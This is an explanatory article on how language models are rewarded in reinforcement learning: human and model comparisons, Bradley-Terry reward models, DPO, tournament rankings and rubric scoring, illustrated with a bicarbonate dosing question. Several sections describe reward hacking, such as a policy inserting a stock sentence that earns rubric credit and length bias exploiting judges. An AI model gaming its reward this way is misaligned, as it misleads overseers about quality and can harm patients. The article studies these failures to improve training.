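# Rewards from rankings, rubrics and self-evaluation in AI training: accuracy and gaming

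## Why some tasks are rewarded by judgement

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its attempts. The model answers a prompt, some procedure gives the answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The model in training is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. Developers use reinforcement learning on language models that have already learned to write by predicting text, to make their answers more accurate, more useful or safer.

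Some tasks can be scored by a simple program, which compares the answer to a sum with the known answer or runs code against tests. Researchers call such rewards verifiable. Most of what people ask of a language model cannot be checked this way. A summary or a piece of medical advice can be good or bad in many ways, so a person or a model has to judge it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, assembled about 20,000 medical training questions, including one whose answer a program can only partly check. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood, with a base deficit (a measure of the imbalance) of 40 milliequivalents per litre. The standard formula multiplies the deficit by the weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents, and a program can check that product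 exactly. But the reference answer then recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the whole deficit quickly can harm the patient. A program that searched for 780 would therefore reward the dangerous recommendation. One that searched for 150 would do better, but it would also pass a lucky guess and fail a carefully argued 140. A good answer needs the right formula, a safe dose, the reason for not giving the full amount and a warning, and it can be worded in many ways.

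Exact checks work very well where they exist. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards. It compared final answers in mathematics, tested code with a compiler and test cases, and checked format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's average single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of reasoning tasks because it had found that models could exploit them in large training runs. It had no rules for general questions, so it used learned rewards for those, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

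*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even when correctness can be checked exactly, somebody still has to decide whether to reward style, consistency and length as well, and how much.

### Where the judgement comes from

The oldest source of judged reward for language models is a choice between two answers. A person, or another model, reads two replies to the bicarbonate question and picks the better one without scoring either. Developers use thousands of such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any single answer a score. It is fitted, usually with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, so that a larger gap in score means a more confident prediction of which answer wins. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people in some domains could compare more easily than they could score, and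 that the comparisons were just as useful for training. The method also suits tasks in which people can recognise good work but can't produce it. Its weakness is that the label doesn't record why the reader chose an answer, which may be the dose in the 150-milliequivalent answer or just its tidy layout. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes this as a loss of granular control, since all the dimensions of quality are combined into one preference.

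A rubric makes the reasons for a reward explicit by listing weighted criteria, often written for one prompt. A judge (a language model prompted or trained to grade) marks each criterion as met or not met, and a weighted sum turns the marks into a reward. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven criteria. Applying the formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each have a weight of five, explaining why the first dose is partial has a weight of four, and lesser criteria cover the working, the patient's data and the risk of overcorrection. In this scheme, an exact check is like a rubric with one criterion that a program can settle, but a judge must interpret whether an answer "explains" the partial dose and can misread it.

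In self-evaluation, the policy supplies its own reward. It may grade its answers, take a vote among several attempts at one question, or use its own confidence as the score. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a current version, in which the model that wrote an answer also judges it, in a separate call for each rubric criterion. Each call includes the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning that led to the answer. Self-evaluation requires no second model and few or no human labels, but the model may miss its own errors. A model that has learned the formula but nothing about overcorrection will recommend 780 and then probably judge that answer correct. A rubric criterion that states the safe dose would catch this error, so the source of the criteria matters as well as the choice of judge.

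### Two ways of optimising against a reward

A developer can use scores to improve a policy's answers by selection alone, without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This requires generating n answers for each one kept. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used n as high as 60,000 to study the effects of very strong selection.

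Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A common algorithm for this is group-relative training, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer to expect for each prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

The algorithm works in four steps. The policy first samples a group of answers to one prompt. The reward then scores each answer. Next, the algorithm standardises the scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Finally, it updates the policy, raising the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in answers with positive standardised scores and lowering it in answers with negative ones. It caps how much credit one update can get for changing these probabilities.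 Suppose the policy writes four answers to the bicarbonate question and a judge scores them as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| About 150, with working and reasons | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| About 150, no working | 0.6 | 0 |
| "A partial dose", no figure | 0.6 | 0 |
| The full 780 at once | 0.3 | −1.41 |

The update makes answers like the highest-scoring one more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring one less likely. The middle two don't affect the update. If all four had scored 0.6, none of them would have affected it.

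The subtraction removes any excess that a judge adds equally to every answer, but not a bonus given only to answers containing a certain phrase, so those answers gain an unfair advantage. The division stretches small differences. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 standardise to exactly the same values as those in the table, so a difference that may be only noise in the judge's scores pushes the policy as hard as a real one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting bias towards prompts on which scores vary little, and a variant of the algorithm that omits the division. The algorithm can also introduce distortions of its own. *OR Else* (2026) reports that earlier researchers traced a drift towards longer answers to the group-relative objective, so answers that grow longer in training don't by themselves prove that the judge favours length.

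Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, and so did DeepSeek for R1. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) still describes 16 attempts per prompt, but at much larger scale, with batches of 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 attempts.

Both methods move the policy's behaviour away from where it started, and KL divergence measures how far. For each answer the optimised policy gives, the calculation takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer is now than under the starting policy. KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats. It is zero for an unchanged policy and one nat for a policy whose answers are all about 2.7 times as likely as before. For best-of-n, it depends only on n. It is about 1.8 nats for 16 answers, 6 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

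Developers commonly add a penalty to the training objective for KL divergence from a reference policy, to keep the model close to behaviour for which the reward is more likely to be right. How much the penalty restrains the model depends on the choice of reference policy. When DeepSeek trained R1, it replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved in total. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same effect, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

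### Inaccuracy, exploitation and falling quality

A judged reward is a proxy reward because it stands in for the true quality of the answer, which nobody can compute. To check whether true quality rises with the proxy reward, researchers use a reference score, a stronger or independent measure that they never train on. Many papers call it the "gold" score, which somewhat overstates its reliability. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score came from a reward model with six billion parameters, because enough human judgements would have cost too much.

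The worry about proxies is older than language models and is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." In AI training, gaming (or reward hacking) means raising the proxy reward without a matching gain in true quality. The term doesn't imply intent by the model, since the algorithm reinforces whatever happened to score well. Overoptimisation is a narrower term. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it, in a way many would accept, as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

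People often confuse three claims that need different evidence: that the reward is inaccurate, that the policy exploits the inaccuracy, and that true quality falls. In the bicarbonate example, a judge that misreads one dose in twenty at random is inaccurate. The policy exploits an inaccuracy if it learns that the sentence "only a partial correction is advisable at first" earns credit whatever dose follows, and starts putting that sentence everywhere, though its doses may be no worse than before. Quality falls only if the answers get worse, for example because the stock sentence has replaced the actual recommendation.

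An inaccurate reward does not by itself make true quality fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues show this for the simplest case, in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, so true quality rises by less than the proxy does, but it keeps rising. If the noise varies as much as quality does, half of each increase in the proxy is real. In their experiments with learned reward models, true quality did eventually fall, so those models' errors cannot all have been of this kind. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two findings are compatible, because the outcome depends less on how often the reward is wrong than on whether its errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

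High accuracy does not rule out exploitation. A reward that is right on 95% of a fixed test set may still contain, in the other 5%, an error that the policy can reliably exploit, and optimisation tends to find it. Measuring accuracy requires trusted labels, while showing exploitation requires examining what the policy has begun to write, and showing a fall in quality requires a reference score tracked during training.

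### From human comparisons to judges and rubrics

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues with simulated robots and Atari games, contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. Meanwhile, the system used their choices to update its learned reward and retrain its policy. Most of the tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. The researchers also found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the policy from gaming the learned reward by exploiting its weaknesses. By 2022 developers had applied the approach to language models for summarising, answering questions and general assistance.

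Models then began to take over the judging. Wolfe describes Constitutional AI, in which a model supervises training using written principles, as a forerunner of rubrics. When the principles change, the developer edits a document instead of collecting new comparisons. Models also often replaced people in pairwise comparisons. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had its own earlier model compare 66,000 pairs of answers, four times each with the order shuffled.

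Rubrics were first used in medical AI for testing. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, scores answers against criteria that physicians wrote. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used the same kind of checklist as a training reward. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the general model Kimi K2 was trained with explicit criteria, and the medical model Baichuan M2 with a rubric generator.

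DeepSeek has gone furthest of these. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, the company stopped using conventional reward models, wrote rubric-guided training data, and had the model being trained judge its own answers. It used reinforcement learning to improve both the judging and the answers, and reduced human annotation to what it calls a minimal set. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but this is the company's assessment of its own system.

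Learning from human feedback is still the dominant approach to aligning language models with human preferences, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026). Rubric rewards are newer, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most work on them treats the choice of judge as a fixed implementation detail, usually using a single model. The paper proposes using several judges and letting the spread between their scores shape the reward.

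## Training a reward model from pairwise comparisons

Developers still widely use a recipe for reward models that OpenAI tested on summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The paper built on Christiano and colleagues' work with simulated robots and Atari games, and applied their approach to language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

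For each post, the researchers gathered summaries from the current policy, the model it started from, some simpler models and the post's writer. Hired labellers then read two summaries at a time and picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these choices. To build the reward model, the team took a language model that could already summarise, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to score the chosen summary higher than the rejected one. They then shifted all the scores by a constant so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Reinforcement learning used the score as its reward, and the cycle could begin again with summaries from the improved policy. Fresh samples help because the reward model has to score whatever the policy writes next, and it is most likely to be right about text similar to its training data.

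People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the advantage came from length, and correcting for it lowered the preference by about five percentage points.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to instructions typed by OpenAI's customers, producing InstructGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, who ranked several answers to each prompt. The reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves reading time because one ranking of four answers yields six pairs, but these pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in a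 single training batch. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### Why comparisons and not marks

Scores out of ten are comparable only if labellers all use the scale in the same way. One labeller's 6 may be another's 8, and the same labeller may grow stricter over an afternoon. Asking labellers to choose between two answers avoids this problem, because a strict labeller is equally strict with both.

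Model judges have the same trouble. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of having judges rank small groups of translations. Averaged over several test sets, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put 56.2% of pairs in the right order when it scored each translation alone and 70.1% when it saw the whole group at once. The gap was widest, 51.3% against 88.9%, on a set full of idioms and slang, where the judge had to tell an expert's translation from a weaker model's. Part of the gap comes from ties rather than reversed orderings, because a judge that scores answers singly often gives several of them the same top score, and the measure counts a tie as an error unless the reference ranking also has one. The distinction hardly matters for group-relative training, because a policy learns nothing from answers with equal scores.

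The same experiments included a much smaller model that also scored translations one at a time but was trained on comparisons. It reached 62.1%, better than Gemini did when scoring translations separately. Comparisons can therefore be worth collecting even if the trained model only scores answers one at a time.

A pairwise comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. Developers who have trustworthy ratings can train a reward model on them directly by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and given ratings. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a standard option, particularly for data that rates several attributes separately. Stiennon's team also used ratings, on a seven-point scale, but to evaluate the finished summaries. The ratings showed that the largest gains were in coverage of the post,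 which preferences alone couldn't have shown.

### How often people agree

Early attempts suffered from disagreement between labellers and researchers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired labellers only 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on sentiment, where guessing would have given 25%. A policy trained on such labels can satisfy the labellers without doing what the researchers wanted.

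Stiennon and colleagues responded by working closely with their labellers. They gave them detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and sent regular feedback. Agreement on pairs then looked like this:

| Who judged the same pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A labeller and a researcher | 77% (±2) |
| Two researchers | 73% (±4) |
| Two labellers | 72% |

Guessing gives 50% agreement on pairs, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Agreement between labellers and researchers on summaries rose from 28% to 54% of the possible improvement over guessing. That is a real gain, but the team had also changed how it collected the data, so we can't attribute all of it to better instructions.

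The researchers agreed with each other no more often than with their labellers, so most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the task itself. This disagreement limits how often any reward model can match a labeller's choice. If two labellers agree 72% of the time, a model that always picked the summary most labellers would prefer could match a single labeller at most about 83% of the time. A model that did much better on such data would have learned something about those particular labels rather than about summaries.

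### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises the loss

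$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \ln\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1.2 to the answer that recommends 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate with reasons, and 0.2 to an answer that recommends the same dose without reasons. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a reader prefers the first. If the reader did prefer the first, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the reader preferred the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

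Each label then changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model had given to the choice the reader did not make. When the first answer scores 1 point higher than the second, a label favoring the first pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, while a label favoring the second pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. If 73% of readers prefer the first answer, these pushes cancel out on average, and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore comes to reflect how divided readers are. A gap of 2 means that 88% prefer the first answer, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do.

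The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73% and the same losses, so training doesn't fix a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose one, and set the average score for human-written summaries to zero. Shifting every score by the same constant doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt. A score of 2 on a medical question and 1 on a poem need not mean that the medical answer is better. When a language model is trained on the scores, their scale matters more than the zero point. If the developer also penalises KL divergence, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight of the penalty.

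The model also assumes that one ordering fits everybody. Suppose three doctors rank a thorough answer, a brief one and a cautious one. The first doctor ranks them thorough, brief, cautious; the second brief, cautious, thorough; and the third cautious, thorough, brief. Two of the three prefer thorough to brief, two prefer brief to cautious, and two prefer cautious to thorough. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, but the actual split is 67–33.

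Such circles may be rare, but readers often disagree with each other. If 60% of readers like short answers and 40% like long ones, the fitted gap in reward is about 0.4, the same as if every reader chose the short answer 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to raise its score, and it can end up writing short answers for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original labellers. This suggests that the results extend to similar contractors, but it is little evidence about wider groups of users.

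### Base model, data and number of passes

Training a reward model requires choosing a starting language model, a set of comparisons and a number of epochs, or passes through those comparisons. The most systematic evidence on these choices comes from *RewardBench 2*, for which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models while varying all three. They used a Tulu set of 270,000 pairs, labelled by GPT-4o rather than people, and a Skywork set of 80,000 pairs curated from existing data. The table gives the best average score for several combinations on their benchmark, where a reward model mostly has to find the one good answer among four.

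| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

The starting model makes a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the Base model after further training to follow instructions, and a scorer built on it does about eight points better than one built on the Base model. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds only about three more. Combining the two datasets beat using either one alone for every starting model on which the team tried all three options. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting model, Tulu data gave better detection of factual errors (74% against 63%), while Skywork data gave better detection of off-topic answers (94% against 71%). These figures come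 from the best runs over several settings, so differences of a point or two mean little.

A second epoch of training often helped in these runs, although developers have usually trained reward models for only one to avoid overfitting. At a moderate learning rate, the score rose from 60.0 after one epoch to 63.5 after two, then fell to 61.9 after three. At the highest learning rate, every extra epoch lowered the score, from 55.6 to 52.9 to 49.8. Overfitting is a risk because each pair has a single label, so a network that memorises its training pairs can always lower the loss further by widening the gap between the two responses' scores, even when real readers would disagree about which is better.

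Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the scorers as rewards to train a policy that started as Tulu 3 8B SFT. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine ability tests. Nine scorers built from the policy's own model family, with matching data, raised this average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Even the overtrained scorer, which scored 49.8 on the benchmark, raised it to 60.2. The strongest of the 17 on the benchmark, at 72.9, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and raised the policy's average only to 54.5. The two families share the same base model, so a scorer can be a poor choice of reward even when it is fairly closely related to the policy.

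The experiments don't establish why this happens. It may be partly because reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, which the team also found. The result comes from one starting policy and 17 runs, so it is not a general law, but it is still sensible to follow the practical advice of copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own family.

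### Explicit and implicit reward models

The scorers described so far are explicit reward models, since a dedicated layer computes the score. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a method from 2023 that does without the separate scorer. It rests on the observation that a language model already defines a reward through the probabilities it gives to answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, the implicit reward is

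$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is usually the model it started as, and β is a fixed positive number. This is the same logarithm that KL divergence averages. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons directly. With β at 0.1, suppose the chosen answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The gap in reward is then 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the model predicts a 53% chance that a reader prefers the chosen answer.

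DPO is much simpler because it doesn't require a separate reward model, and its results can be close to those of training with one. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the best policy trained against an explicit reward model scored 60.7, and a model trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3.

However, implicit models tend to score answers less accurately than explicit ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause by training both kinds from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. Their results on one puzzle contradict the popular explanation that implicit models are less accurate because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The puzzle was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is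 hard to solve but easy to check. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it couldn't produce a single valid route.

They attribute the difference to wording. An explicit scorer computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with the same meaning tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words, so raising the reward for "give about 150 milliequivalents first" may leave the reward for "start with roughly 150 mEq" unchanged, or even lower it. Rewording therefore hurts implicit models more, although they did as well as explicit models or better on entirely new subjects.

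### Ranking used directly as the reward

If comparisons are more reliable than scores, a developer can reward answers for beating others in their group instead of scoring each one, because group-relative training uses only the differences within a group. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generation. A judge compares every pair of images made from one prompt, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. For four answers that the judge ranks consistently, the calculation goes as follows.

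| Comparisons won | Reward | Standardised advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The last column is calculated from the average reward, 0.5, and the standard deviation, 0.37. Its values are the same whether the best answer is far better than the worst or all four answers are nearly identical.

Wang and colleagues proposed using win rates to stop division by the standard deviation from exaggerating small differences between marks. Win rates are always well spread out, so the division no longer inflates these differences. They also describe the method as robust to small biases in the judge, which seems too generous. When answers are nearly equal in quality, a judge's slight but consistent preference for longer ones is enough to decide every comparison, and the longest answer then receives the full +1.34.

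Ranking also disables two safeguards that work with ordinary scores. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses both: it leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so that small gaps in reward lead to small updates, and it makes no update when all the rewards in a group are equal. With win rates, the gaps are the same size in every consistently ranked group, so leaving out the division doesn't make updates smaller when the answers are close in quality. If the judge has to name a winner in every comparison, four answers can never all tie, because the six comparisons between them produce six wins, which don't divide equally among four. Four equally good answers will therefore still produce an update. Such updates cancel out over many groups if the judge picks at random, but they add up if it has a consistent bias.

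Ranking is justified, then, only if judges order answers more reliably than they score them. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a judge score the same group of travel-planning answers repeatedly. The marks for a single answer varied about as much between repetitions as the marks for different answers varied within the group, so most of what the policy would have learned from them was noise.

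Comparing every pair takes many comparisons, 28 for just eight answers. Zhang and colleagues tried five tournament designs and chose a seeded knockout. The judge first compares each answer with a reference answer, which the policy writes by always taking its most probable next word. These results set the bracket, which pairs the strongest answer with the weakest so that good answers don't eliminate each other early. This takes 14 comparisons for eight answers. The resulting policy won 32.5% of its contests against a fixed set of baseline answers, almost the same as the 32.9% from comparing every pair. Knockouts and other formats without seeding did worse, at 28% to 30%.

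In the main experiment, the tournament policy won 41.8% of travel-planning contests, while a policy trained on separate marks won 16.4%. Some of the gain may come from extra information, because the tournament judge also read each attempt's reasoning and tool use, while the judge that gave separate marks saw only the final answer.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write research reports and changed only how judgements became rewards, keeping the judge model, the training data and the number of attempts the same. In their tournaments, the judge compares reports two at a time and the winners advance. The tournament can run several times with new pairings, and each report's points are added together.

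| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours | Score, first epoch | Score, second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate marks (average of five methods) | 8 | 11 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Every pair | 28 | 89 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 60 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 63 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 68 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Comparing responses works better on average than marking them separately, but takes five to eight times as long to run. The details are less certain, because each row of the table except the first comes from a single training run and the scores vary widely between epochs. Using three tournaments gave the best result in the table after one epoch but the worst of the four tournament settings after two. One of the five methods based on separate marks reached 50.7 in the second epoch, the same as comparing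 every pair. The same judge model supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so a policy that had learned what that judge scores highly would look better than it was.

The judge that compares answers may also need training. In the usual method, described in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the judge writes a critique of two answers and names a winner. It earns a reward of 1 if the winner matches the preference label and 0 otherwise. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can earn the reward half the time by guessing, whatever its critique says. The paper did find critiques that were inconsistent with their verdicts.

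The average reward from ranking also can't show whether a model is getting better or worse. The wins in a group always add up to the same total, so when the judge compares every pair and always names a winner, the average stays at 0.5 throughout training. Yang and colleagues therefore used the training reward only to check that the calculation was running normally, and measured progress on a separate benchmark.

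## Scoring answers against a rubric

The average reward from a rubric can rise as the policy improves, unlike the average reward from ranking. A developer can also see which criteria an answer missed. Using a rubric requires writing the criteria, deciding how much each one counts, and combining a judge's marks into a single number.

### Who writes the criteria

According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), 262 physicians spent 11 months creating HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of clinical conversations, and wrote about 48,000 criteria for it. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. About 85% of the criteria it applied were specific to one conversation, 30% described something to avoid, and the median summary was graded on 12.

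Few developers can afford this for training data, so models write most training rubrics. A model that sees only the question tends to restate it or list generic virtues, so researchers give it more to work from. Gunjal and colleagues supplied a reference answer, asked for 7 to 20 criteria, and got 7.5 on average. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had small models write answers of varying quality, then asked a larger model to list the ways an answer could fail and rate the importance of each from 0 to 100. Policies trained on these checklists did better than policies trained on checklists drawn from the instruction alone on two of three tests, and roughly the same on the third. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains the rubric writer itself, rewarding it for criteria that expert human writing meets but the policy's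 writing doesn't.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of model-written rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat, built in three stages. First, a model drafts criteria from the question, a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. The second stage merges drafts from different companies' models, since each model's drafts have their own gaps. In the third, a model studies two excellent answers and adds criteria that separate the excellent from the exceptional, so that a strong policy can still improve. The team trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from each stage. Its HealthBench score was 60.9 with rubrics from one model and a plain prompt, and rose to 63.8, 65.0 and 66.2 as the three stages were added.

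In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with physicians' rubrics and with model-written rubrics scored within about a point of each other on HealthBench, provided the model had a reference answer to work from. Without one, the policy scored about four points lower. Expertise seems to matter, but the reference answer can supply it. Having physicians revise model-written drafts did help in *ClinAlign* (2026), where policies trained on the revised rubrics scored higher on six of seven measures. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, reports that human-revised rubrics are generally stricter. This suggests that people mostly tighten criteria that are too lenient or too vague.

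### From marks to a reward

HealthBench sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request. RubricHub uses programs to check countable criteria, such as word limits. Some researchers prefer finer marks than "met" and "not met". *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows half credit, and Viswanathan and colleagues sample 25 scores from 0 to 100 from their judge and average them.

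Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion's description fits the answer, and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

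Each rubric item has a weight. An answer's score is the total weight of the requirements it meets and the faults it avoids, divided by the maximum possible total.

A shortened rubric for the bicarbonate question might have four items: a safe dose (5), the reason for giving only part of the deficit (3), the working (2), and a fault, telling the reader to give the full deficit at once (−4). An answer that gives a safe dose and the working, omits the reason and avoids the fault earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 of 14 points, or 0.79. If the judge wrongly credits "give a partial dose at first" as the reason, the reward rises to 14/14, or 1.0, and adding the actual reason would not increase it.

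HealthBench calculates its score differently. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that points run from −10 to +10, an answer loses a fault's points if it commits that fault, and the total is divided by the available positive points only. Any result below zero becomes zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this calculation as the standard choice for training. With this method, the example answer scores 7/10, or 0.70. If it also committed the fault, it would score 0.30, compared with 0.50 under the first formula.

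In group-relative training, that mostly makes no difference, although it looks like a much harsher penalty. For any one prompt, both formulas are straight-line functions of points earned minus points lost, so standardising the rewards within a group gives identical values. The results differ only where the second formula cuts off at zero. An answer that commits the fault and does nothing right nets −4, and one that commits the fault but explains the partial dose nets −1. Both then score zero, so the policy can't learn that the −1 answer is better.

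*Rubric-Grounded RL* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring an answer on separate criteria has two advantages over a single pass-or-fail verdict. Early in training, when nearly every answer fails, partial credit still distinguishes half-right answers from bad ones. The judge's errors also partly cancel out if they are independent across criteria. With 16 equally weighted criteria, the typical error in the total score is then a quarter of the error on one criterion. The errors are probably not fully independent, though, because the same judge reads the same answer each time, and a confident tone could make it lenient on many criteria at once.

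### What the weights do

Under Gunjal and colleagues' full rubric for the bicarbonate question, a weighted sum can score a dangerous answer above a safe one. Suppose the safe answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours and adds nothing else, while the dangerous one applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly, and recommends giving all 780 at once. With the rubric's numerical weights, the safe answer earns 6 of 23 points (0.26) and the dangerous one earns 8 (0.35), so group-relative training would push the policy towards the dangerous answer.

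In the training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with one value per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The safe answer now scores higher than the dangerous one, but only by 0.36 to 0.32.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the general problem as criteria compensating for one another, so that easy points make up for a critical failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving some criteria a veto, so failing one cancels the credit from all the others. It also reduces the extra credit for excelling on a single criterion. A veto would fix the bicarbonate example, but it would also make the judge's mistakes more serious, since one wrong mark on the vetoing criterion decides the whole reward.

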